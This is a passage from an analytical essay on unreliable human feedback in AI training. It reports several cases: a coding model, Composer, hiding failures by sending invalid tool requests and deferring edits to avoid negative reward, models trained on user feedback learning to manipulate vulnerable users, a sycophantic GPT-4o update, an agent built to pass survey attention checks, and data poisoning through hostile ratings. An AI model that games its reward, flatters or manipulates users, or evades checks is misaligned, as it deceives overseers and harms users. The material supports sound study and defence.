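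Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The overlap between these majority labels and GPT-4's labels was 40% when annotators worked without suggestions and 81–87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions made annotators more confident but didn't save time, although part of the extra time may have gone on a question about how helpful they were. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Annotators passed simple comprehension checks as often with suggestions as without, so they hadn't stopped reading.

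The new labels changed the conclusions someone might draw from the data. The label for people who based their vaccination decision on data appeared on 4 of 200 quotations without assistance and on 19 with it. The new labels also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed and surplus labels, was 0.47 against unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases.

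Some of those suggestions may have been good, and unaided annotators might have missed them. The task has no answer key, so the experiment can't show which set of labels was better. It also doesn't show how experts would respond, since the annotators were crowdworkers. But 0.79 isn't an independent measure of GPT-4's accuracy, because GPT-4 helped produce the standard it was measured against.

The same labels can then train the next model, which makes the next suggestions. As a rough model of this loop, suppose annotators accept the suggestion a share s of the time and otherwise judge for themselves. If the model applies some label to a fraction m of items and independent annotators would apply it to a fraction q, the assisted labels have a rate of

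$$q' = s\,m + (1-s)\,q$$

The gap between the model and these labels is m − q′ = (1 − s)(m − q). For the majority labels above, an overlap of 81–87% would correspond to an s of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. If s = 0.75 and the model applies a label to 60% of items when independent annotators would apply it to 20%, the assisted annotators apply it to 50%. A developer who uses the assisted annotators' labels to grade the model sees a gap of 10 points when the real one is 40.

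A new model that learns to match the assisted labels applies the label to 50% of items. The next round lowers this to 42.5%, and after five rounds it is still about 29%. In this simple version, the loop slows the correction but doesn't prevent it, because people sometimes judge items without following the model. The greater risk is that the developer sees the small measured gap and stops early. The correction would also stall if annotators gradually came to understand the label the way the model applies it. This calculation assumes they don't.

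### Why agreement between graders is not accuracy

When there is no answer key, developers often rely on how well graders agree. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five annotators agreed 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time with suggested labels already highlighted. The annotators had all seen the same suggestions in the second case, but someone who saw only the agreement rates would conclude that the task had become clearer or the annotators better.

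Like Kohli's model judges, people can make the same mistakes as each other, even without a model's suggestions. They may have trained in the same field, or they may check the same things because they each have only a few minutes. Shared mistakes can make less accurate graders agree more often. Two graders who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes agree on 68% of yes-or-no verdicts, while two who are each right only 60% of the time agree on all of them if they make the same mistakes.

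Wen and colleagues' programming study allows a rare comparison of agreement with accuracy, because a full set of tests could show whether each program worked. Two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If the evaluators had shared only some ability to recognise working programs, the correlation between their verdicts would have been about 0.49², or 0.24. Most of their agreement must have come from something else they shared, such as writing similar simple tests.

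This matters when developers choose an automatic grader to replace expensive human graders. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that compares the work of industry experts and AI models on economically valuable tasks, includes an automated grader to make grading more accessible. One natural way to check such a grader is to measure how often it agrees with people. In Wen and colleagues' study, the two easiest tests agreed with the human evaluators more closely (a correlation of 0.59) than the full test suite did (0.49). A developer who chose a grader on that basis would have picked the two easiest tests, which missed the same bugs as the evaluators.

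Agreement is stronger evidence when the graders worked separately and used different methods. A developer can learn more by giving some graders much more time, or letting them run the work in its real setting, then checking whether their verdicts change.

### Approval from live users

Users have one clear advantage over hired annotators because they know what they wanted. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best experts on responses to their own requests, particularly as those requests move into subjects that hired annotators know little about. But the quality of users' feedback is harder to control, because a company can slip questions with known answers into an annotator's work but can't decide what its users ask.

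In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it was *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

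An invented example shows how a shift in weights can do this. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.3 less than a frank one on the primary reward and 0.5 more on the user reward, which is based on clicks. If the user reward has a fifth of the total weight, agreeing lowers the combined reward by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14, so training discourages it. If the user reward has two-fifths, agreeing raises the combined reward by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.02, so training encourages it, even though neither reward has become less accurate.

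The users who clicked were probably honest. They liked the answers when they read them, and a small trial before the launch showed the same. The model also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, though none of those the company used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. It began rolling the model back three days after completing the launch.

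In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that turns out badly within the period OpenAI measures. The diagnosis is tentative, because OpenAI calls it an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

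A trial with a small group of users can also miss harm that affects only a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This is possible because a model's answer depends on the conversation so far, so it can learn to treat people who respond to manipulation differently from people who would object.

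If 20 of the coding assistant's 1,000 weekly respondents were vulnerable, and manipulation turned all 20 from rejecting its work to approving it, the approval rate would rise by two points, which is less than it can move by chance. These experiments show that good behaviour towards nearly all users is weak evidence of good behaviour towards the rest. They don't establish how often such manipulation happens in products, because real people may be harder to read or manipulate than simulated ones.

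Developers can look at what users do and rely less on what they say. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that after they trained Cursor's coding model on its users' responses, its edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code than the previous version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Code that remains is better evidence than a click of approval because the user has to keep working with it. The evidence is still incomplete, since people also keep code with faults they haven't noticed.

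Composer also learned to exploit gaps in what Cursor recorded. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model sent an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. This closely resembles the case of the installation agent that discarded its error messages, except that Composer did not have to fool a person. Both agents did better by leaving a failure out of the record than by recording it honestly. Cursor fixed the problem by treating invalid requests as failures.

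Composer later began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with when real users are trying to get something done, and that each hack amounts to a bug report. This is reasonable for faults that show up in a monitored rate, as both of these presumably did, but less reassuring for code that works today and becomes impossible to maintain next year.

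Most Composer sessions are short, and feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between check-ins, and they think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete outcome. It may be clearer for faults that appear as soon as someone runs the program. But a user who returns after an afternoon to forty changed files will probably check a smaller share of the work, and may have little besides the agent's own summary for judging the rest.

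## Careless, strategic and hostile feedback from people

The annotators and users in the previous section reported what they believed, even when they had seen too little of the work to judge it. Other people report things they don't believe, or answer without forming a belief. Their reasons largely determine how much harm this does and how a developer might notice it.

| Motive | What the person gains | Pattern in the data | Why averaging may not remove it |
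|---|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | The same pay for less work | Random clicks, one answer to everything, or a model's answers | Random clicks average out, but people who copy the same model share its mistakes |
| Moving the outcome | A product or ranking closer to what they want | Exaggerated ratings on the questions they care about | Exaggeration moves the average, and one side may exaggerate more |
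| Doing damage | Harm to a company or its users | Ratings that look ordinary except on a chosen target | Few honest people rate the target, so little pushes back |

Without an answer key, honest mistakes and dishonest ratings are both harder to detect, so annotators risk less by cheating. Suppose an annotator saves 40 cents' worth of time by not reading a pair of responses, but loses $20 in pay if the company finds out. Cheating pays if the chance of getting caught is below 2%. Now suppose a tenth of the questions have known answers, and the company treats any wrong answer to those as proof of cheating. An annotator who guesses gets half of them wrong, so the chance of getting caught on each question is 5%, and doing the work pays better. But if the annotator copies a model that gets 95% of the known questions right, the chance falls to 0.5% and cheating pays again. When the question is which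 response a person prefers, there may be no known answers to check against.

### Annotators who submit a model's answers

Most recent estimates of this kind of copying come from online surveys, which recruit through some of the same platforms as labelling projects. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk met at least one of these criteria. The Prolific figure represents only four people, none of whom admitted using AI. Nobody knows which answers came from a model, and some of the admissions on Mechanical Turk may have been careless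 clicks.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) compared seven platforms using five tests for AI agents, including typing patterns and hidden instructions that only a machine would read. At least one test flagged 6.0% of respondents on Prolific and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. A preprint funded by Prolific reported lower rates, flagging fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

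These studies partly measure different things. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who use a model to help with their answers from agents that complete a whole survey. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used tests aimed at agents, which may miss a person who pastes in a paragraph. By contrast, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study tried to copy or paste something. People do that for many reasons, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

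Some of what looks like automation is done by people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an industry of people who fill in surveys for money, trade advice on getting past the checks, and buy and sell worker accounts. The large and consistent gap between platforms is probably more useful to a developer than any single estimate.

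Asking people not to use AI may help. Of the 50 Prolific participants who got this request, Xu and Malkin suspected none of using AI, although with groups this small the difference between them could be due to chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were now of very low quality, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies.

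Dropping the fastest respondents wouldn't catch the copiers either, since suspected AI users took a median of 10 minutes and everyone else took six. Their answers were also more alike, so a majority vote may not remove them. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, their answers averaged 0.54 with one another, compared with 0.35 for the other participants. If 30% of annotators copied a model that always gave the same answer, and five annotators answered each question, at least three of the five would be copying it on about 16% of questions. The model's answer would win those votes however the others voted.

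### An agent that passes attention checks

The usual defence against careless respondents is an *attention check*, a question that anyone who reads it can answer. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an autonomous agent that completes surveys. The agent runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and answers as a person with an assigned age, income and level of education. It keeps track of its earlier answers and makes plausible typing mistakes. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8%. Some surveys also try to detect machines with tasks that are easy for a model but beyond most people, such as writing a program in FORTRAN. The agent declined 97.7% of these tasks.

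Rothschild and colleagues object that passing a survey's checks once is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that verifies devices and follows behaviour across many surveys. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the question, but the distinction is sound. Results from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also suggest that checks can catch some agents. Commercial agents that worked alone with an improved version of Westwood's instructions failed at least one of the study's tests every time. No test caught an agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them. But that agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so nobody would use it to save effort.

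Many of these tests rely on typing or written answers, but a rating is often a single click, so almost the only way to check it is to compare it with other people's ratings.

### Scoring raters without an answer key

*Peer prediction* scores people by how well their answers predict one another's. The simplest version pays raters whenever they agree, so they can all get paid by answering "A" to every question. The *correlated-agreement* mechanism corrects this by subtracting the rate at which a rater's answers match a peer's answers to different questions. Someone who always answers "A" matches the peer equally often on the same question and on different ones, so their score averages zero.

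Suppose raters choose the better of two responses, A or B, and each is better half the time. Honest raters are right on 80% of questions and make independent mistakes. Two honest raters agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions, and their answers to different questions match 50% of the time, so each scores 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

Now suppose two raters copy the same model. The model's usual answer is right on 70% of questions, and the model gives it in 90% of its responses. Two copiers who query the model separately agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions, so they score 0.32. Copying scores nearly twice as high as honest work, even though only 66% of the copied answers are right.

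Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, deal with this by *conditioning* on the model's answers, which means comparing only questions that the model answered in the same way. Their mechanism works as follows:

1. The company puts the questions to a model itself and records each answer, Z.
2. It sorts the questions into groups by Z, so that all the questions where its model answered A are together.
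3. Within each group k, it works out which pairs of answers, h from one rater and l from another, occur together more often than chance:

$$\Delta(h,l \mid k) = P(h,l \mid k) - P(h \mid k)\,P(l \mid k)$$

4. A pair with a positive Δ counts as agreement. With two options, this usually just means giving the same answer.
5. A rater gains a point for agreeing with a peer on a question, and loses a point if the same answer also agrees with that peer's answer to another question in the group.
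6. The final score averages these points, weighting each group by its share of the questions.

If the model always gave the same answer when asked the same question, every copier would answer A to every question in the group where the company's model had answered A. Copiers would then match one another as often on different questions as on the same question, so they would score zero, like people who always answer A.

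In the example, the model's answers do vary. On questions where the company's model answers A, each copier also answers A 82% of the time, so two copiers' answers to different questions in that group match 0.82² + 0.18² = 70.5% of the time. The table below shows the same calculation for other pairs.

| Pair of raters | Agreement on the same question | Plain score | Matches on different questions, same model answer | Conditioned score |
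|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 68.0% | 0.180 | 51.8% | 0.162 |
| Two copiers | 82.0% | 0.320 | 70.5% | 0.115 |
| One honest rater, one copier | 59.6% | 0.096 | 56.1% | 0.035 |

Honest work now scores best, but copying still scores well above zero. Zhang, Pang and colleagues can guarantee that no form of cheating beats honesty by more than a small margin only if the company's recorded answer explains nearly all of what copiers' answers have in common with one another and with the truth. The example does not meet this condition, because a second response from the model gives information about its usual answer that the first didn't.

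It also failed in their data, which consisted of labels for offensive comments, people's preferences between chatbot responses, and five language models' answers to the same questions. Answers from the same model remained correlated after conditioning on another of its answers. When the company and the copiers used different models, the copiers' answers often remained substantially correlated with people's answers.

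People's answers were generally more correlated with each other than copiers' answers were with people's or other copiers', provided the company used the same model as the copiers. This weaker assumption is enough to make honesty a better strategy than copying or guessing on some of the questions. It doesn't deter someone from working out an honest answer and then blending it with the model's to raise the score, although few people who want to save effort would do that.

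To test detection, they replaced some labellers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or usually gave the most common label. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen original labeller would outscore a randomly chosen cheater. On the preference data, this chance was 85% with the conditioned mechanism, 70% without conditioning and 65% with simple agreement. On labels for hateful comments, conditioning made little difference (85% compared with 84%).

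These results are probably better than a company would get, because GPT-4 supplied both the copied answers and the ones used to catch them, while a company would have to guess which model its annotators use. The models are old, and newer ones may match people's judgements more closely. The score still rewards agreement, so an expert who notices a bug that everyone else misses would lose points.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

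Some raters judge carefully but misreport their judgment to influence the outcome. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each say how much explanation an assistant should give, from 0 to 10, and the developer trains it to match the average. Ana wants 3, Ben wants 6 and Chloe wants 7. If they are honest, the average is 5.33. Chloe can raise it to 6.33, closer to what she wants, by reporting 10. Ana can then bring it back to 5.33 by reporting 0, and Ben can move it to exactly 6 by reporting 8. Now none of them can gain by changing their answer. The developer has reports of 0, 8 and 10, all false, and would think the three disagree far more than they do.

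Adding more raters won't solve this if one side exaggerates more than the other. If half of the users want 3 and say so, while the other half want 7 and say 10, the average is 6.5 instead of 5, whether there are a thousand users or a million. An approve button leaves less room to exaggerate, but users of the coding assistant could still reject good work until the company supports their favourite framework.

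One solution is to use the median, the middle report. With honest reports it is 6, and it stays at 6 if Chloe reports 10 or Ana reports 0. Chloe could move it only by reporting less than 6, which would take it further from what she wants. But the median ignores how strongly people feel. If two raters mildly prefer 8 and a third finds anything above 2 unusable, the median is still 8.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls an RLHF training method *strategyproof* if no labeller can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever data the other labellers provide. A relaxed version allows each labeller a small gain from misreporting. Misreporting here means pretending to have different preferences throughout, because a labeller who changes individual answers might be correcting mistakes.

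Strategyproofness is a demanding standard, but it covers only one labeller acting alone. Chloe could still move the median if she had two extra accounts. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also assumes that the labellers represent the wider population, which is doubtful when users choose when to click a feedback button.

### Votes that change a ranking

Public leaderboards give people a reason to misreport their preferences, because a higher rank is good publicity for a model's developer. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested how easily votes could change the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' responses. To avoid tampering with the real site, the researchers added votes to a copy of its records, which contained about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. Hundreds of new votes were enough to improve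 a model's rank, and 500 votes would be about 0.03% of the total.

Manipulators did much better by voting in every contest than by voting only when their chosen model appeared. If the site paired models at random, the chosen model would appear in about one contest in 65. But the site calculates all the ratings together, so a vote against a close rival can help the chosen model even when it isn't in the contest. The researchers also tested several defences and concluded that the site needs stronger ones.

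Polls are vulnerable for a similar reason. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have changed which candidate led. At $6.23 per survey, the agent that evaded every test could supply 52 responses for about $324, though a manipulator would also need panel accounts and invitations to the polls. Using the agent to earn the $1 payment would lose money, but $324 is a small expense for someone trying to change a headline.

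False responses can each look normal. When Westwood told the agent to favour the Republicans, the share of its answers that backed a Republican for president in 2028 rose from 38.3% to 97.3%, while the party affiliations it reported hardly changed. A pollster who checked only whether the sample had the right mix of Democrats and Republicans would have missed the manipulation.

In both cases a small number of votes matter because the contest is close. The same could happen when a developer uses ratings to choose between two nearly equal versions of a model.

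### Hostile ratings from ordinary users

A hostile person may not care about the average. *Data poisoning* means adding training data to make a model behave badly, and earlier research usually assumed that the attacker could write that data directly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who have only an ordinary user's access, so they can write requests and rate the responses but can't edit them.

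They simulated this mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. The main experiments used 2,000 ratings, of which 10% were hostile. The training method, KTO, learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

To estimate the most this kind of training could achieve, they first gave the attacker direct access to the training data. The model then chose a false claim in 97% of questions with two options and repeated it in 93% of its answers to open-ended questions. The results for ordinary users, in the next table, were weaker and much less consistent.

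| What the attacker wanted | Two-option questions, before | Two-option questions, after | Open-ended questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 5% | 51% to 65% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No lasting effect |
| Code with a security flaw | – | 53% | 60% |

On the open-ended questions, which are closer to real use, the false claims had no effect with up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were hostile. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them hostile, the model produced the attacker's content in 16% of its answers. The most worrying result for a company with a coding assistant is that insecure code was much easier to instil, probably because the model could already write it and the ratings only had to make it do so more often.

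Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. When they mixed 100 hostile ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. They attribute this to the hostile ratings all pushing in the same direction, while the ordinary ones are about other things and don't cancel them. An average over all users would hide such an attack, since 100 ratings in 10,100 can't move the overall approval rate by more than about one percentage point.

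Standard tests would probably miss it too. The models' scores on TinyMMLU, a short benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, barely changed, and after training on false news they rose by about two points. Good scores aren't evidence of clean data, because Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned training data in ways that raised benchmark scores.

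It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial products, because the models were small, the feedback logs were simulated, and companies may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. The training method may also matter more than the researchers suggest. With DPO, the method described in the previous section, they report 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They call these results comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%.

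### Looking at a rater's whole record

A single false rating can look like an honest mistake, but people who give false ratings tend to do it repeatedly. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested whether this repetition could help filter them out. Their simulated users each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from the labels. The classifier's error rate was 4% when all the users were honest and 31% when half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

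One filter removed individual labels that disagreed with a model's predictions, which lowered the error rate to 19%. A second filter also removed everyone whose labels disagreed too often, which lowered it to 12%. The second filter worked better against trolls who marked everything as safe or everything as unsafe, but the two did equally well against lazy users.

But it failed against trolls who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. Training on all the data gave an error rate of 21%, and the five methods that removed or relabelled data raised it to between 28% and 38%. Missed trolls don't fully explain this, because the method with the worst result caught 63% of the trolls' examples without discarding any honest ones. A filter based on the model's own predictions is likely to be weakest on subjects where the model can't tell good labels from bad ones, and an attacker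 can choose those subjects. An attacker can also spread the ratings over many accounts, so that each account has only a short record.

### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

A filter that stops known attacks may fail against the next one, especially if the attacker can watch how the model changes after each update. *Certified* defences aim to prove a limit on the harm that any attack can do under stated assumptions. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, extend such proofs to attackers who adapt during training. They assume that each new piece of feedback, z_t, follows

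$$z_t \sim (1-\epsilon)\,P + \epsilon\,\delta(z_t^{\text{adv}})$$

Each piece of feedback comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε, and an attacker chooses it with probability ε. The *contamination rate*, ε, is the largest share of feedback that may come from an attacker.

In the worst case for a simple average, every hostile response is a rejection. If 80% of honest users approve of the coding assistant and a fraction ε of responses is hostile, the measured approval rate is then 0.8(1 − ε), which is 76% when ε is 5%. Apart from chance variation, hostile rejections alone could explain a fall to 70% only if ε were 12.5%.

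A model that keeps learning is harder to analyse, because each hostile rating changes how it responds to the next. Let θ be the model's current parameters, θ′ its parameters after the next update, and ℓ(θ) the harm it does in its current state. The defender looks for a function λ and a number C such that, for every θ and every rating the attacker could send,

$$\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) \le C$$

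Adding up this inequality over many updates cancels all the λ terms except the first and the last. If λ is bounded, the average harm per update therefore can't exceed C in the long run, however cleverly the attacker adapts. Bose and colleagues calculated such limits for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which make decisions by adding up weighted features. They also used the limits to choose safer training settings. In tests on images with ε between 1% and 5%, the three attacks they tried always did less harm than the limit.

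Bose and colleagues also applied the method to reward learning, but only with a very simple reward model. An existing language model, BERT, turned each response into a list of numbers, and training adjusted only the weights on those numbers. They leave training whole neural networks on human feedback to future work, so nobody could yet use these guarantees to certify the kind of RLHF run that developers do.

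The guarantees also depend on what the defender counts as harm. In the image tests, harm meant average error on ordinary data, which Hillel and colleagues' attacks left almost unchanged. The same mathematics could protect a narrower target, such as the security of code that handles passwords, but the defender would have to know in advance that someone might attack that target. The defender must also know an upper limit on ε. Finally, the proof assumes that the distribution of honest feedback stays the same, so the defense can't distinguish an attack from a real change in what users want.

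## How a learner decides whether to follow or discount a surprising signal

When approval of the coding assistant falls from 80% to 70%, its developers have to decide how much to revise their estimate of how well it works. They should revise it quickly if users' needs have changed, but barely at all if that week's clicks were unreliable. Good methods exist for making this choice when the unreliability is accidental, but they can fail badly when someone deliberately manipulates the feedback.

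### How far to move after one surprise

In the simplest version of the problem, a hidden quantity, such as the true approval rate, drifts a little each week, and the developers see only a noisy reading of it. The *drift variance*, v, measures how much the hidden quantity tends to change between readings. The *noise variance*, s, measures how far a reading tends to be from the truth. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve and the developers know v and s, the best estimator is the *Kalman filter*. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, write it as

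$$m' = m + \alpha\,(o - m), \qquad \alpha = \frac{w+v}{w+v+s}, \qquad w' = (1-\alpha)(w+v)$$

Here m is the current estimate, w is its variance and o is the new reading; m′ and w′ are the updated values. The *gain*, α, is the share of the surprise that is added to the estimate. The gain rises with drift, because an old estimate goes out of date faster, and falls with noise, because each reading carries less information.

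After many readings, the gain settles at a constant value. If P stands for w + v, the settled values satisfy

$$P^2 = v\,(P+s), \qquad \alpha = \frac{P}{P+s}$$

When the noise variance and the drift variance are both 1, P is 1.618 and the gain is about 0.62. If only the drift variance drops, to 0.01, P is about 0.105 and the gain is about 0.095, so the same surprise moves the estimate less than a sixth as far.

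With 1,000 responses a week, chance alone gives the measured approval rate a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The higher gain would be right if the true rate also tended to move by 1.3 points a week, and the lower gain if it tended to move by about 0.13 points. After one reading of 70%, the estimate would fall from 80% to 73.8% with the higher gain and to 79.0% with the lower. If the readings stayed at 70%, the higher gain would close 94% of the gap in three weeks, while the lower gain would take about seven weeks to close half of it.

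A ten-point fall doesn't fit either set of assumptions, because it is far larger than the usual drift or noise. But a Kalman filter with fixed drift and noise variances applies the same gain to every surprise, however large. To do better, a learner has to estimate those variances from the readings.

### Telling drift from noise

Drift and noise both make readings more variable, so variability alone can't separate them. The useful difference is that drift lasts and noise doesn't. If d_t is the change from one reading to the next, then

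$$\text{Var}(d_t) = v + 2s, \qquad \text{Cov}(d_t, d_{t+1}) = -s$$

The covariance is negative because a reading that is too high by chance produces a rise followed by a fall. Suppose the weekly changes have a variance of 3. If all of that variance comes from drift, a rise of three points is followed, on average, by no further change. If it all comes from noise, the same rise is followed, on average, by a fall of 1.5 points. With enough readings, the two equations give both v and s.

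Piray and Daw call the noise variance *stochasticity* and the drift variance *volatility*. Their model deals with the harder case in which both change over time. It keeps many candidate pairs of values, runs a Kalman filter for each pair, and gives more weight to the pairs that predict the readings well. They tested it on simulated data with two levels of each variance. For those levels, the formula above gives these ideal gains:

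| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift variance 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Drift variance 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The model's learning rate rose with drift and fell with noise, as it should. When Piray and Daw removed the model's ability to estimate one of the two, its learning rate changed in the wrong direction as that one increased.

A learner that mistakes noise for drift can change its gain in the wrong direction. As a rough example, suppose a learner assumes that the noise variance is always 1 and attributes any extra variability to drift. If the drift variance is really 0.5 and the noise variance rises from 1 to 3, the variance of the changes between successive signals becomes 6.5. The learner then infers a drift variance of 4.5 and raises its gain from 0.50 to 0.84, when it should lower it to 0.33. A learner that assumes the drift variance is always 0.5 makes the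 opposite mistake. If the drift variance rises to 1.5 while the noise variance stays at 1, this learner lowers its gain from 0.50 to 0.43, when it should raise it to 0.69.

Animals seem to respond to the pattern of surprises too. In one classic experiment, rats learned that a moderate shock followed a tone. Those that then had a few trials without the shock learned faster when a stronger shock followed the tone. But animals rewarded on only some trials throughout training are slower to stop responding when the rewards end. Piray and Daw's model reproduces both results because it infers change from a sudden break in a steady pattern and noise from constant irregularity.

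All of this assumes that noise is independent from one observation to the next. That assumption fails when a group of hostile accounts rejects the assistant's work every week, because the effect persists, as it would if users' needs had really changed. A learner that uses persistence to tell drift from noise would treat the attack as drift, and might even raise its gain.

### When to raise an alarm

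If the worry is a sudden change, developers can use a detector that looks for a *change point*, the moment at which the process behind honest feedback changes. One of the oldest is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. It keeps a running score of how much better the recent data fit a "changed" distribution, p₁, than the normal one, p₀:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right)$$

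The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Suppose p₀ is 80% approval and p₁ is 70%. Each rejection then adds ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, to S, and each approval subtracts about 0.13. While approval is 80%, S tends to fall and stays near zero. At 70%, S rises by an average of about 0.028 per response.

Raising the alarm threshold, h, makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h observations. Setting h to 11.5 guarantees an average of at least about 100,000 responses, or nearly two years of the assistant's feedback. A real fall to 70% would trigger the alarm after roughly 400 responses, less than half a week. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add only about 80 responses to that delay.

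Small changes take much longer to detect. With the same threshold, a CUSUM tuned to detect a fall from 80% to 79% would need well over 30,000 responses, more than half a year's worth. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that CUSUM is optimal by a standard measure of worst-case delay, so reducing that delay would mean more false alarms.

But an alarm doesn't identify its cause. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, points out that detectors based on a model's errors treat every alarm as a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, even though they also go off when only the mix of inputs has changed. For example, if more users bring the assistant hard tasks, approval can fall even though users would judge any given piece of work as before. Retraining in response can waste labels and make the model's confidence less accurate.

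Oda built a monitor that separates these two cases, and it made no mistakes in 40 runs on artificial data. But the monitor wouldn't settle the developers' question. If a redesigned button records approvals as rejections, the relation between the work and the recorded verdict has changed. In Oda's terms that calls for retraining, which would be the wrong response.

### Drift that someone has planted

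Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish two ways an attacker can fake a change in the data. In an *instance-based* attack, the attacker inserts individual corrupted examples, such as good code marked as bad. These may not set off a drift detector, but they can slow or distort the response to a real change. In a *concept-based* attack, the false examples agree with one another and look like a genuine new pattern. They can trigger a false alarm or cancel out the evidence of a real change happening at the same time.

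To compare the two, they used 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, each with 1 million to 9.6 million examples. They used five standard detectors and one of their own to determine when a classifier should adapt. For the instance-based attacks, they flipped 5% to 25% of the labels. For the concept-based attacks, they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each.

With 5% or 10% of labels flipped, the classifiers got worse but were still usable. At higher rates, those with standard detectors often came close to guessing. The concept-based attacks did more damage, leaving classifiers with standard detectors worse than guessing, even though 100 false patterns contain only 25,000 examples, at most 2.5% of the shortest stream. A small amount of coherent false data did more harm than a much larger amount of scattered false data, presumably because the detectors treated the coherent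 data as a new situation and adapted to it.

This effect is surprisingly large, since a classifier should be able to recover after a short false pattern ends. The instance-based attacks were also milder than the definition suggests, because Korycki and Krawczyk chose the labels at random, while a real attacker would choose the most damaging ones.

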